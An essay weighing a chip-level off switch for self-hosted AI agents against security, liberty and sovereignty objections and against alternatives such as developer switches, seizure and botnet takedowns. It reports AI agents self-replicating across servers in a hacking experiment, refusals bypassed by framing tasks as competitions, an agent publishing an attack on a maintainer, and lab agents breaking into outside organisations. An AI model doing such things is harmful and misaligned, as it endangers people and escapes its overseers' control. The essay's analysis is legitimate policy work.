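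The pause button is meant to stop people from creating a dangerous model. An emergency halt for self-hosted agents would be needed if that failed and people already had the weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, comes closer to this situation. It argues that if the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model became public, it could be effectively impossible to prevent people from running it on unmonitored clusters. If only a limited group had the weights, the authorities might be able to stop further spread, but they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

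A supporter of the off switch would reply that restraint is impossible only because the chips in those clusters have no override. That is a reason to build an override into new chips before such a model exists, but doing so would not change the chips already sold.

Supporters can also point out that the alternatives at that stage are drastic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses what to do about a rogue AI that has spread through computer networks. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but according to the paper, governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human existence. The paper also discusses a proposal by RAND's Michael Vermeer for a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down the rogue one, and notes that the hunter would probably need to be just as unconstrained.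 A chip-level halt looks moderate by comparison, because the equipment survives and the issuer can turn it back on.

### How dangerous self-hosted agents could become

The evidence that an agent could cause a catastrophe is mostly forecasts. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a rogue AI could become a new kind of threat to national security, alongside states and terrorist groups. It cites AI companies' own policies, in which the companies acknowledge that future models could cause "large-scale devastation", for example through cyber weapons or biological agents. A company's warning about its own future models is weak evidence that they will be able to do this. But if a closed model does gain this ability, the lags described earlier suggest that models people can run at home may gain it about a year later.

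There is more direct evidence on whether an agent could escape its owner's control by copying itself. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, called this danger "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says METR's threat model involves agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that once a population of such agents is loose, nobody can force all of them to shut down. *The Closing Window* notes, however, that an agent might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

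AISI's RepliBench suite tests the component skills of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of a protected system, setting them up on new computers and staying there. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a task. Air and colleagues report that success in AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate.

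A model can complete separate tasks in a controlled setting much more easily than it can replicate itself in the real world, where systems have defenders and one failure can end the attempt. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a server through a weakness in its website, find login details, copy a model and its harness across, and start the copy running. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The closed models couldn't copy their own weights, so they copied those of the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

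| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was released nine months after Opus 4. The best open-weight result came from a model with only 27 billion parameters. It ran on one A100 in the experiment, and a compressed version of a model that size fits on a gaming graphics card. Refusals were a weak barrier, because the team could often get past them by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

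The copies could also make further copies. The team rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, using a different weakness each time. Each machine had its own copy of the weights, so switching off the original would not have stopped the others.

However, the researchers had made the targets easy. Each website had one simple weakness, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The prompt also gave the agent the target's address. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with enough graphics memory, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that an agent could escape its owner's control, but it doesn't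 show that one could spread widely today.

It also tested what agents can do when told to replicate, so its results are most relevant to the case of a malicious owner. There is less evidence that agents would replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and put under operational pressure. Models usually behave this way in situations that researchers have designed to provoke it.

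### Agents that have already done harm

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent, whose owner nobody knew at first, then published a 1,100-word attack on him. Willison (2026) found signs that the agent was running on OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent accused Shambaugh of discrimination and hypocrisy, and later apologised.

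The owner later came forward anonymously, as Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. They called the project a social experiment and said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication. They usually sent the agent messages of five to ten words, such as one telling it to reply to people without asking first. After the attack, they told it to be more professional and left it running for six more days. Shambaugh can't verify this account. He gives a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it.

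If the owner's account is true, the owner was clearly careless, but the agent could have been stopped without an off switch in the chip. It ran on a virtual machine and used models from several outside companies. Any of those companies could have refused to serve it, although the owner switched between them so that none could see everything it did. GitHub, where it submitted code, could have closed its account. In the end Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down, and it stopped posting on GitHub. The much more serious break-in at Hugging Face involved a model in OpenAI's own tests, so that wasn't a self-hosted agent either.

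Carelessness seems to be a common cause of harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) presents a system that rebuilds reported incidents offline, each with a control version that leaves out only the suspected cause. The system reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications. Most of the incidents that did real-world harm involved no attacker, only an agent that missed an ordinary hazard while doing its job. When the system put agents running on five current models in the same situations, they repeated the original error 18% to 33% of the time.

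That supports the premise that some owners won't prevent harm, but many of these incidents have cheaper remedies than a new kind of chip. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models. The paper also recommends keeping the passwords for live systems out of the agent's reach. A careless owner might keep such precautions if the software made them the default, but a malicious one would remove them. The need for a last defence therefore comes much more from malicious owners and from agents that have spread beyond their owners' control.

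### The reply to the charge of tyranny

Even a power that nobody intends to misuse could later fall into the wrong hands. Bostrom acknowledges this risk with mass surveillance, warning that a system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". The same worry applies to a switch that could turn off everybody's computers.

Supporters reply that refusing to build the switch may not prevent tyranny, because governments would take harsher powers after a disaster. Bostrom expects that if easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without a chip-level halt, a government facing a catastrophic agent might shut down networks, search homes or ban private ownership of powerful computers, and officials would be writing those rules in a panic. Bostrom argues that a well-intentioned project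 begun in calmer times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a more dangerous crash programme unnecessary.

If governments wait until a catastrophic agent exists before building the switch, they won't have it in time. Bostrom points out that the warning before a disaster could be as short as hours or days, while surveillance systems take years to build. The problem is worse for chips, which take years to redesign and years more to replace.

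But an early start reduces the risk of tyranny only if a standing override is less likely to become oppressive than a government without one is to take hasty emergency powers after a disaster and have those powers become oppressive. If, to use invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that a disaster leads to hasty powers and a 50% chance that those powers become oppressive, the override would need less than a 5% chance of becoming oppressive. That assumes the override would prevent the hasty response altogether. The real threshold is probably lower, because a frightened government could use the override and take the emergency powers as well.

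Supporters therefore need a switch that is hard to abuse. Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before a surveillance system can operate. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has proposed an all-or-nothing halt for AI hardware, which would prevent the issuer from singling out one owner. Bostrom adds that some net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in exchange for protection against mass destruction, but he does not conclude whether it would be.

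## The case against anyone holding such a switch

A person can accept that self-hosted agents may become very dangerous and still think that nobody should be able to switch off other people's computers. Opponents have three reasons: a deliberate weakness in a chip helps attackers too, the power to halt people's agents threatens their freedom, and governments won't rely on chips that another government can stop. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others. A switch that no hacker could break, for example, would still let its holder halt other people's agents.

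### A weakness that attackers could use

Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its graphics processors run MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres, so an attacker who learned to trigger the switch could do harm far beyond AI.

Nvidia also argues that an override would go against ordinary security practice. Engineers use several layers of protection so that one failure can't bring down a whole system, and an override would create a single point of failure. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that could leak data, governments and companies hurried to fix them, and Nvidia sees no sense in adding another flaw on purpose.

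Nvidia does not object to remote control if the owner is in charge of it. Many phones, for example, have optional software that lets their owners find or erase them remotely. But the company calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Nvidia's alternative, a switch controlled by the owner, would help a careless owner who learns on holiday that her agent has gone wrong. It wouldn't help with a malicious owner, who would never use it, or an unwitting host, who wouldn't know there was anything to stop. It therefore covers only the careless owner, where the case for a chip-level override is weakest.

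Nvidia also had money at stake. It published the statement in English and Chinese after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that China accounted for $17 billion of Nvidia's sales, or 13%, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the industry by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, points out that chip companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up.

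Since then, Nvidia has moved away from purely optional tools. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software for data centres, later called Fleet Intelligence, which customers could choose to install. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the software to verify where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Checking a chip's location is much less intrusive than stopping it, so Nvidia can still oppose kill switches without contradicting itself. But these customers can no longer refuse the tool, which weakens the company's distinction between optional software and imposed controls.

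None of this makes the security argument wrong. Computer scientists who had no financial stake in chip sales were making it long before Nvidia had a reason to make it.

### The Clipper chip and what it teaches

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to protect calls from everybody except the government. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key, an arrangement called key escrow. Police with legal authority could collect both halves and listen to the calls.

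For the police to decrypt a call made with a Clipper device, the call had to carry a block of data identifying the chip whose key they needed. The receiving chip checked this block and would not work if the check failed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the check was too weak. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed, usually in under an hour. The caller would then have strong encryption that the police couldn't undo. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up on the plan within a few years.

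Nvidia presents the flaws in Clipper as openings for malicious outsiders, but Blaze's attack let users escape the government's control without exposing anybody's calls. This suggests that a skilled owner might defeat an off switch while honest owners still lived with its drawbacks.

The argument resumed in 2015, when American and British leaders asked for a way into encrypted phones and messages. Fifteen computer scientists, including Blaze and the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, answered in *Keys Under Doormats*. They pointed out that secure messaging systems often delete each key after use so that a later break-in can't expose old conversations. Government access would undermine that protection. It would also make systems more complicated, which would lead to new mistakes that attackers could exploit. Whoever kept the keys would become a target for criminals and foreign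 spies.

An expiring licence doesn't raise the worry about exposing conversations, because the issuer's key signs permissions but can't decrypt anything. The worries about complexity and creating an attractive target still apply. An off switch also adds a danger that wiretapping doesn't, since a chip without a licence stops working, while a tapped phone can still make calls.

| | Clipper chip | Expiring licence |
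|---|---|---|
| What the authority holds | A copy of every chip's secret key | A key that signs permission to run |
| What a thief could do with it | Listen to calls | Run chips without permission |
| What happens if the authority's system fails | Calls continue, but police can't listen | Chips stop as their licences run out |
| How an owner might escape | Forge the data the police need | Defeat the licence check |

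The supporters' best reply is that a good design has no stop command to steal. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, a valid licence can only add to a chip's allowance. Someone who copied the signing key could run chips that the issuer had refused to license, which would ruin the switch as a defence but wouldn't turn off hospital scanners. To stop machines, an attacker would have to keep the issuer from signing or delivering licences until the existing ones ran out. With weekly licences, engineers would have several days before half the chips stopped. Designers could also exempt medical and safety equipment, or give every chip a baseline allowance of computation that needs no licence.

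That is a good answer to the fear of a hacker with a kill command, but a weaker one to the risk of a long outage. A baseline allowance big enough to run a scanner might also be big enough to run a small agent. The security argument is therefore a strong objection to a hidden or instant stop command, but it is mainly a concern about reliability when applied to an openly documented licence that lasts for days.

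### What people lose when their agents stop

Today, switching off someone's agent is mostly an inconvenience. The liberty argument is about a future in which agents bargain, pay bills, write to courts and organise meetings for people who have come to depend on them.

Tenants in a dispute with their landlord might rely on AI agents to compare rents, draft legal papers, collect money for a common fund and arrange for everyone to turn up at the hearing. If somebody halted the agents that week, the tenants would lose their legal help, their way of managing the fund and their means of organising all at once. They could still speak, vote and go to court, but the landlord's lawyers and software would still be working, and the tenants might no longer know how to do the agents' work themselves.

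Opponents think this would be wrong even if the issuer never refused anyone. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with her. His example is a slave whose kind master always leaves him alone. The master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has to watch his moods and try to please him. It seems plainly wrong to call this slave free, yet he would be free under the definition many people use, which is the absence of interference.

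Pettit calls this condition domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, that is, without having to consider her interests. Freedom as non-domination means that nobody has such power over you, even if they never use it. Suppose the tenants' licences have arrived every week for ten years. If the issuer could refuse them at will, the tenants would still have a reason not to annoy the issuer. A promise to use the switch only in emergencies wouldn't remove that reason, because keeping the promise would depend on the issuer's goodwill.

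Supporters of a backstop can use Pettit's theory too. His definition of domination covers only arbitrary power, and he thinks that laws need not dominate people who have effective control over those who make and apply them. Courts can already order the police to seize a computer, and someone who held a switch under equally strict rules might not dominate anyone. The argument therefore depends on whether anything can bind the holder that tightly.

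Private people can also dominate each other. If someone's agent could kill millions whenever he liked, everybody else would depend on his goodwill, much as a slave depends on his master's. This is the strongest reply to the liberty argument, but it applies only to agents that are that dangerous.

### Coups and lasting tyranny

The liberty argument also concerns the worst a government could do with the switch. *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines how tyrannies end. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died, partly because their successors were less committed and partly because freer countries offered a comparison. Caplan feared that a world government would remove the comparison and that new technology could help rulers keep control. He guessed a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and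 last for a thousand more. A single worldwide issuer would fall well short of a world government, but it would hold a power that no rival state could escape.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, deals with a nearer danger. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but advanced AI could do that work instead. The paper warns about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A targeted halt, which stops chosen owners' agents while everyone else's keep running, could also create that exclusive access, because its holder could turn off opponents' agents without needing better ones.

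A government can already freeze bank accounts and cut off electricity, but many people have to carry out those orders, and some may object. To halt a chip, the issuer only has to withhold a signature.

Supporters reply that an all-or-nothing halt would be of little use in a coup because it would stop the plotters' own chips too. This argument holds only if government and military chips contain the override, and governments would have obvious reasons to exempt them. Supporters can also argue that the plotters might be a private group with its own hardware, in which case a halt could help defeat them.

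### Chips that another state can stop

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator as claiming American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claim.

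Less than three months earlier, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The interview may have prompted the regulator's questions, and it would have given any government that read it a reason to ask them. The prospect of a foreign off switch can therefore damage trust even in chips that don't have one.

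Because of that distrust, Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement to be political. Countries could respond to a foreign override by building their own chips or buying from a country that didn't require one. Either response would also weaken the switch as a defence, because an agent could run on chips the switch didn't cover.

Supporters' best answer is that no single country has to hold the switch. Several countries could have to agree before anyone used it, although Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Alternatively, each country could have its own issuer, so only France could halt chips in France. This would largely meet the sovereignty objection, but the halt would fail wherever the local government was slow, hostile or itself the agent's owner. Some countries might also accept a foreign override in return for better chips, but only while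 those chips remained clearly better.

### The Chip Security Act

The American measure closest to this debate, the Chip Security Act, deals with smuggling. It would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips had not ended up in places such as China. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version that Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking this for exported chips.

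The check could be an inspection, a statement from a trusted company or a signal from the chip. With the signal method, a server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from less than about 150 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer.

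The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and that the group doesn't want them either. Under Huizenga's narrower text, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The text therefore doesn't require a kill switch, but it doesn't ban one either. It also leaves the department's other export powers unchanged and lets it require improved security mechanisms later.

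Huizenga's version excludes chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. An agent running on a gaming card in the United States would be outside the Act on both counts.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it, with few changes, in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

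The industry's claim that chip tracking may be impossible has become harder to defend. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

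Foster still wants to require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would do so. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This requirement is much closer to a chip-level override than anything in the Act. But a check made only when a chip connects might not stop an agent whose owner keeps the machine offline.

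## Whether the other defences would be exhausted

The argument for a chip-level off switch depends on every other defence sometimes failing. If a bank, the police or an internet provider could have stopped the same agent, it is hard to see why anybody should hold a standing power over everyone's computers. The table shows how well the main alternatives would work against an agent that already has its own copy of a model.

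| Defence | Malicious owner | Absent owner | Agent spread over many machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's switch | No effect | No effect | Works only on copies that call a hosted model |
| Owner's own tools | He leaves them off | Work if she set them up beforehand | Work where the host has them |
| Locked accounts and payments | Slow him down; he can open or steal others | Stop most of the harm | Each copy may use different accounts |
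| Cutting the internet connection | Works until he finds another | Works | Needs many providers in many countries |
| Seizing the machine | Works if police can find and reach it | Works, but may take days | Too many machines |
| Patches and defensive AI | Protect some targets | Protect some targets | Also slow the spread |
| Liability | Deters those who fear punishment | Encourages care in advance | The hosts did nothing wrong |

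### Switches held by developers

Governments can sometimes force a developer to cut off a model it hosts. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The laboratories' accidents that summer suggest that noticing a rogue agent can be harder than stopping it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and METR later found that about 700 had taken part. Hugging Face raised the alarm on 16 July by disclosing a break-in. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were the likely culprits until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Once it knew, it could act against all of them because it was running the model.

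Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. Meta had a similar incident (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In all these cases, the company that built the model also hosted the agent, so it already had the power to stop it. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can attack outsiders without being asked to, but weak evidence that chips need an off switch.

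The developer of a self-hosted agent can no longer stop it or see what it is doing. A chip-level halt would provide another way to stop the agent, but somebody would still have to notice the harm and trace it, probably with less information than OpenAI had about its own tests.

### What the kill-switch bills reach

Most of the "kill switch" legislation of 2026 would strengthen the developer's switch. The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would order a company to act, but the company itself would carry out the order on its own servers.

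The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down completely.

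In an emergency the process would go as follows:

1. The Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. This could be a loss of control, an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.
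2. The secretary orders a proportionate response, which could be anything from suspending an account to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, and tells users where it can.
4. If the company objects, it has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.

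A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the scheme would still rely on private companies to cooperate.

The bill may not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only companies that offer the technology to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that an agent that has broken out of a test is no longer in one, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue the opposite.

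A downloaded model also falls outside the bill. Suppose a company runs Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own server for its own staff. The bill doesn't cover the company, because it offers nothing to third parties and earns far less than $500 million from the model. Moonshot might meet both thresholds, and an American order might even persuade it to close its hosted service, but it has no means of stopping the copy on the company's server, whatever the penalty.

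Lieu accepts this. In August he said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, and called them "a difficult problem". He left open the possibility of including them in an alert system later.

The bill does leave some room to widen its scope, because the Homeland Security secretary would update its definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available. But purely personal, academic and non-commercial use would remain exempt. Even if the secretary extended the bill to every commercial user of an open model, the duty to maintain a shutdown capability would fall on the person running the agent, and a criminal would not comply, though a careless business might.

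The other proposals have much the same limit:

| Proposal | Who would stop the AI | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, on a federal order | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company, on its own decision | Failed to pass by unanimous consent on 16 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (House) | The company | Introduced on 24 September |
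| FRONTIER Act | The company, on a federal order | Introduced in July; a revised text is awaited |
| California's recommendations | The company, on a state order | Published in November; not binding |

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, said his AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he wanted the companies to decide when to use it. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the attempt to pass the bill quickly and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

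The FRONTIER Act is mainly about audits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could stop an American company from releasing a dangerous open model, which is more useful here than a shutdown order, but it couldn't recall a model already released.

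California went further in September, when its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order asking officials and outside experts to study an emergency shutoff. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order did not require companies to install one. It also reports that in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. The bill's final text applied that duty only to models still under the developer's control, so it would not have covered downloaded copies either.

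The resulting report recommends that the state be able to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. This power is better suited to an emergency than the federal bill, which requires an incident to have already occurred. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes it as a power for cases where companies such as OpenAI refuse to contain their own systems. The legislature would first have to pass the proposal, and members could not propose new bills until 7 December.

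The federal bills may have better prospects in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He still hopes to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Before the election, President Trump threatened to veto Democratic legislation. However, Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, calls AI one of the few areas with support from both parties. Even if all these proposals became law, nothing would change for the owner of a downloaded model.

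### Tools that owners control

An owner with her own switch doesn't need the developer's help. Security companies have begun to sell businesses such switches, including CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch and Nvidia's Sentry. These tools can work on self-hosted agents as well as rented ones. They can also act while the owner is asleep, if she has set in advance which behaviour should trigger a halt.

Few organisations seem ready to use an off switch. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% said they had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had expected 60%. Households are probably less prepared.

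The Stop Rogue AI Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler announced in September, would help. It would have the government's standards institute write guidance on tracking agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) presents the bill as a way for businesses and federal agencies to find and stop agents inside their own networks. Much of this would apply to self-hosted agents, which is unusual among the bills, but it depends on an organisation that wants to stop the agent.

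The absent owner would lose little if an automatic halt were on by default, and she could restart the agent when she returned. But an agent with full control of its machine might remove the halting tool, so the tool should run somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a separate device that controls the network connection.

### Accounts, payments and internet connections

A bank or website can lock an agent's account quickly, affecting one person, and can unlock it if the lock was a mistake. That would probably be enough for an absent owner's agent, which normally uses accounts in her name.

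A malicious owner can prepare for account freezes by giving the agent a dozen stolen accounts and some cryptocurrency, so that it moves to the next account whenever a company closes one. Freezing accounts would still slow him down and cost him money. It wouldn't do much against an agent that breaks into computers through software flaws, because such an agent doesn't need an account on its target.

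Cutting the internet connection is blunter but stops all of this at once. The internet provider can identify the customer behind an IP address and disconnect the line. An agent in an empty house could not then get back online. A malicious owner could switch to a mobile phone, a neighbour's wi-fi or a satellite dish. He could also hide his IP address by routing traffic through other people's machines. Each new connection gives investigators another chance to find him, but this may take days that they don't have.

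Neither measure affects an agent that does its harm offline. For example, a model helping its owner design a biological weapon needs no bank account or internet connection. This is perhaps the hardest case for the ordinary defences. It is also very hard for a chip-level off switch, because nobody has a reason to refuse the machine's licence if nobody outside knows what it is doing. If police learned of the plot from an informant or a suspicious purchase, they would want to arrest the owner and search his house whether or not the chip could be switched off.

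### Seizing the machine

Seizing the hardware is the strongest defence on this list against a malicious owner. It removes the agent, the weights and any notes or backups in the same room. The police can arrest the owner at the same time, whereas a chip-level halt would leave him free to buy another machine.

Police can also act quickly. American federal judges can issue warrants by telephone, and officers can enter without one when waiting would put lives in immediate danger. If they know the address, the whole operation might take hours, whereas under the licence schemes described earlier, a chip with a weekly licence would run for another three and a half days on average after a refusal.

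To halt one owner's chip by refusing his licence, the issuer must know which chip he has. If the authorities know that, they often also know where the chip is or who bought it, and can send someone to shut it down. A targeted halt therefore adds something only when they can identify the chip but not reach it, for example because the owner has moved it or because it is in a country whose police won't help.

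The second possibility is real. In 2014 the United States charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, with running one of the world's most damaging networks of hijacked computers. The FBI offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but Russia has never handed him over. If he had been running an AI agent in his flat, a warrant from an American court would not have stopped it.

Seizure also fails when there are too many machines, because a police force can't raid ten thousand houses in a morning. Most of the people in those houses would be victims.

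### What happened with botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Botnets are the closest known precedent for an agent that has spread across many machines, because the computers' owners don't know they are hosting them. Police and technology companies have been taking botnets down for well over a decade, with mixed results.

| Botnet | Infected computers | First appeared | Takedown | Return |
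|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million | 2011 | June 2014 | New variant in under six weeks |
| Emotet | 1.6 million | 2014 | January 2021 | After nearly ten months |
| Qakbot | 700,000 | 2008 | August 2023 | New attacks in under four months |

The computer counts are US government estimates. Each takedown took days at most once investigators were ready, but getting ready took far longer. The three botnets had been active for roughly three, seven and fifteen years by then.

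The authorities acted on the infected machines remotely. With Emotet and Qakbot, they seized the servers that sent out the criminals' commands and used the same channel to distribute a program that removed or disabled the infection. GameOver Zeus was harder because its machines also passed commands to one another, so there was no single server to seize. Investigators had to redirect the infected machines to a substitute server. This cut off the criminals' control, but the infection stayed on the machines until somebody cleaned them.

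Cleaning the infected computers was slow. The US Justice Department reported on 11 July 2014, 39 days after announcing the takedown, that their number had fallen by 31%. At that rate, the number would take about ten weeks to halve. The delay was tolerable because the remaining machines could no longer receive orders. An agent with its own copy of the weights doesn't need orders, so every machine still running it could continue to do harm.

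None of the three takedowns was permanent, but the returning botnets were generally weaker. Emotet's operators had to start again with new victims, and the security company Lumen counted about 130,000 infected machines in the four months after Emotet returned. That is 8% of the earlier count, although that count covered more than twice as long a period.

An agent would be harder to stop than a botnet in that it could do without the command channel that made these takedowns possible. But its size would make it easier to stop. Botnet software is tiny and runs on almost any computer, while even a fairly small capable model needs around 16 gigabytes of fast memory, which most household machines lack. On a machine with enough memory, the owner might notice the graphics card running at full power all night, and security software could look for an unexpected 16-gigabyte file.

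Microsoft and the antivirus companies can already reach many of these machines through regular updates. Microsoft has used Windows updates for years to distribute a tool that removes common infections, and it could remove a known agent the same way. The agent might alter its files or turn the updates off, and some hosts would be servers that don't run Windows. Still, for machines whose owners don't know they are hosting an agent, these updates are already close to an emergency off switch, and one that the owner can refuse.

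### Patches, defensive AI and liability

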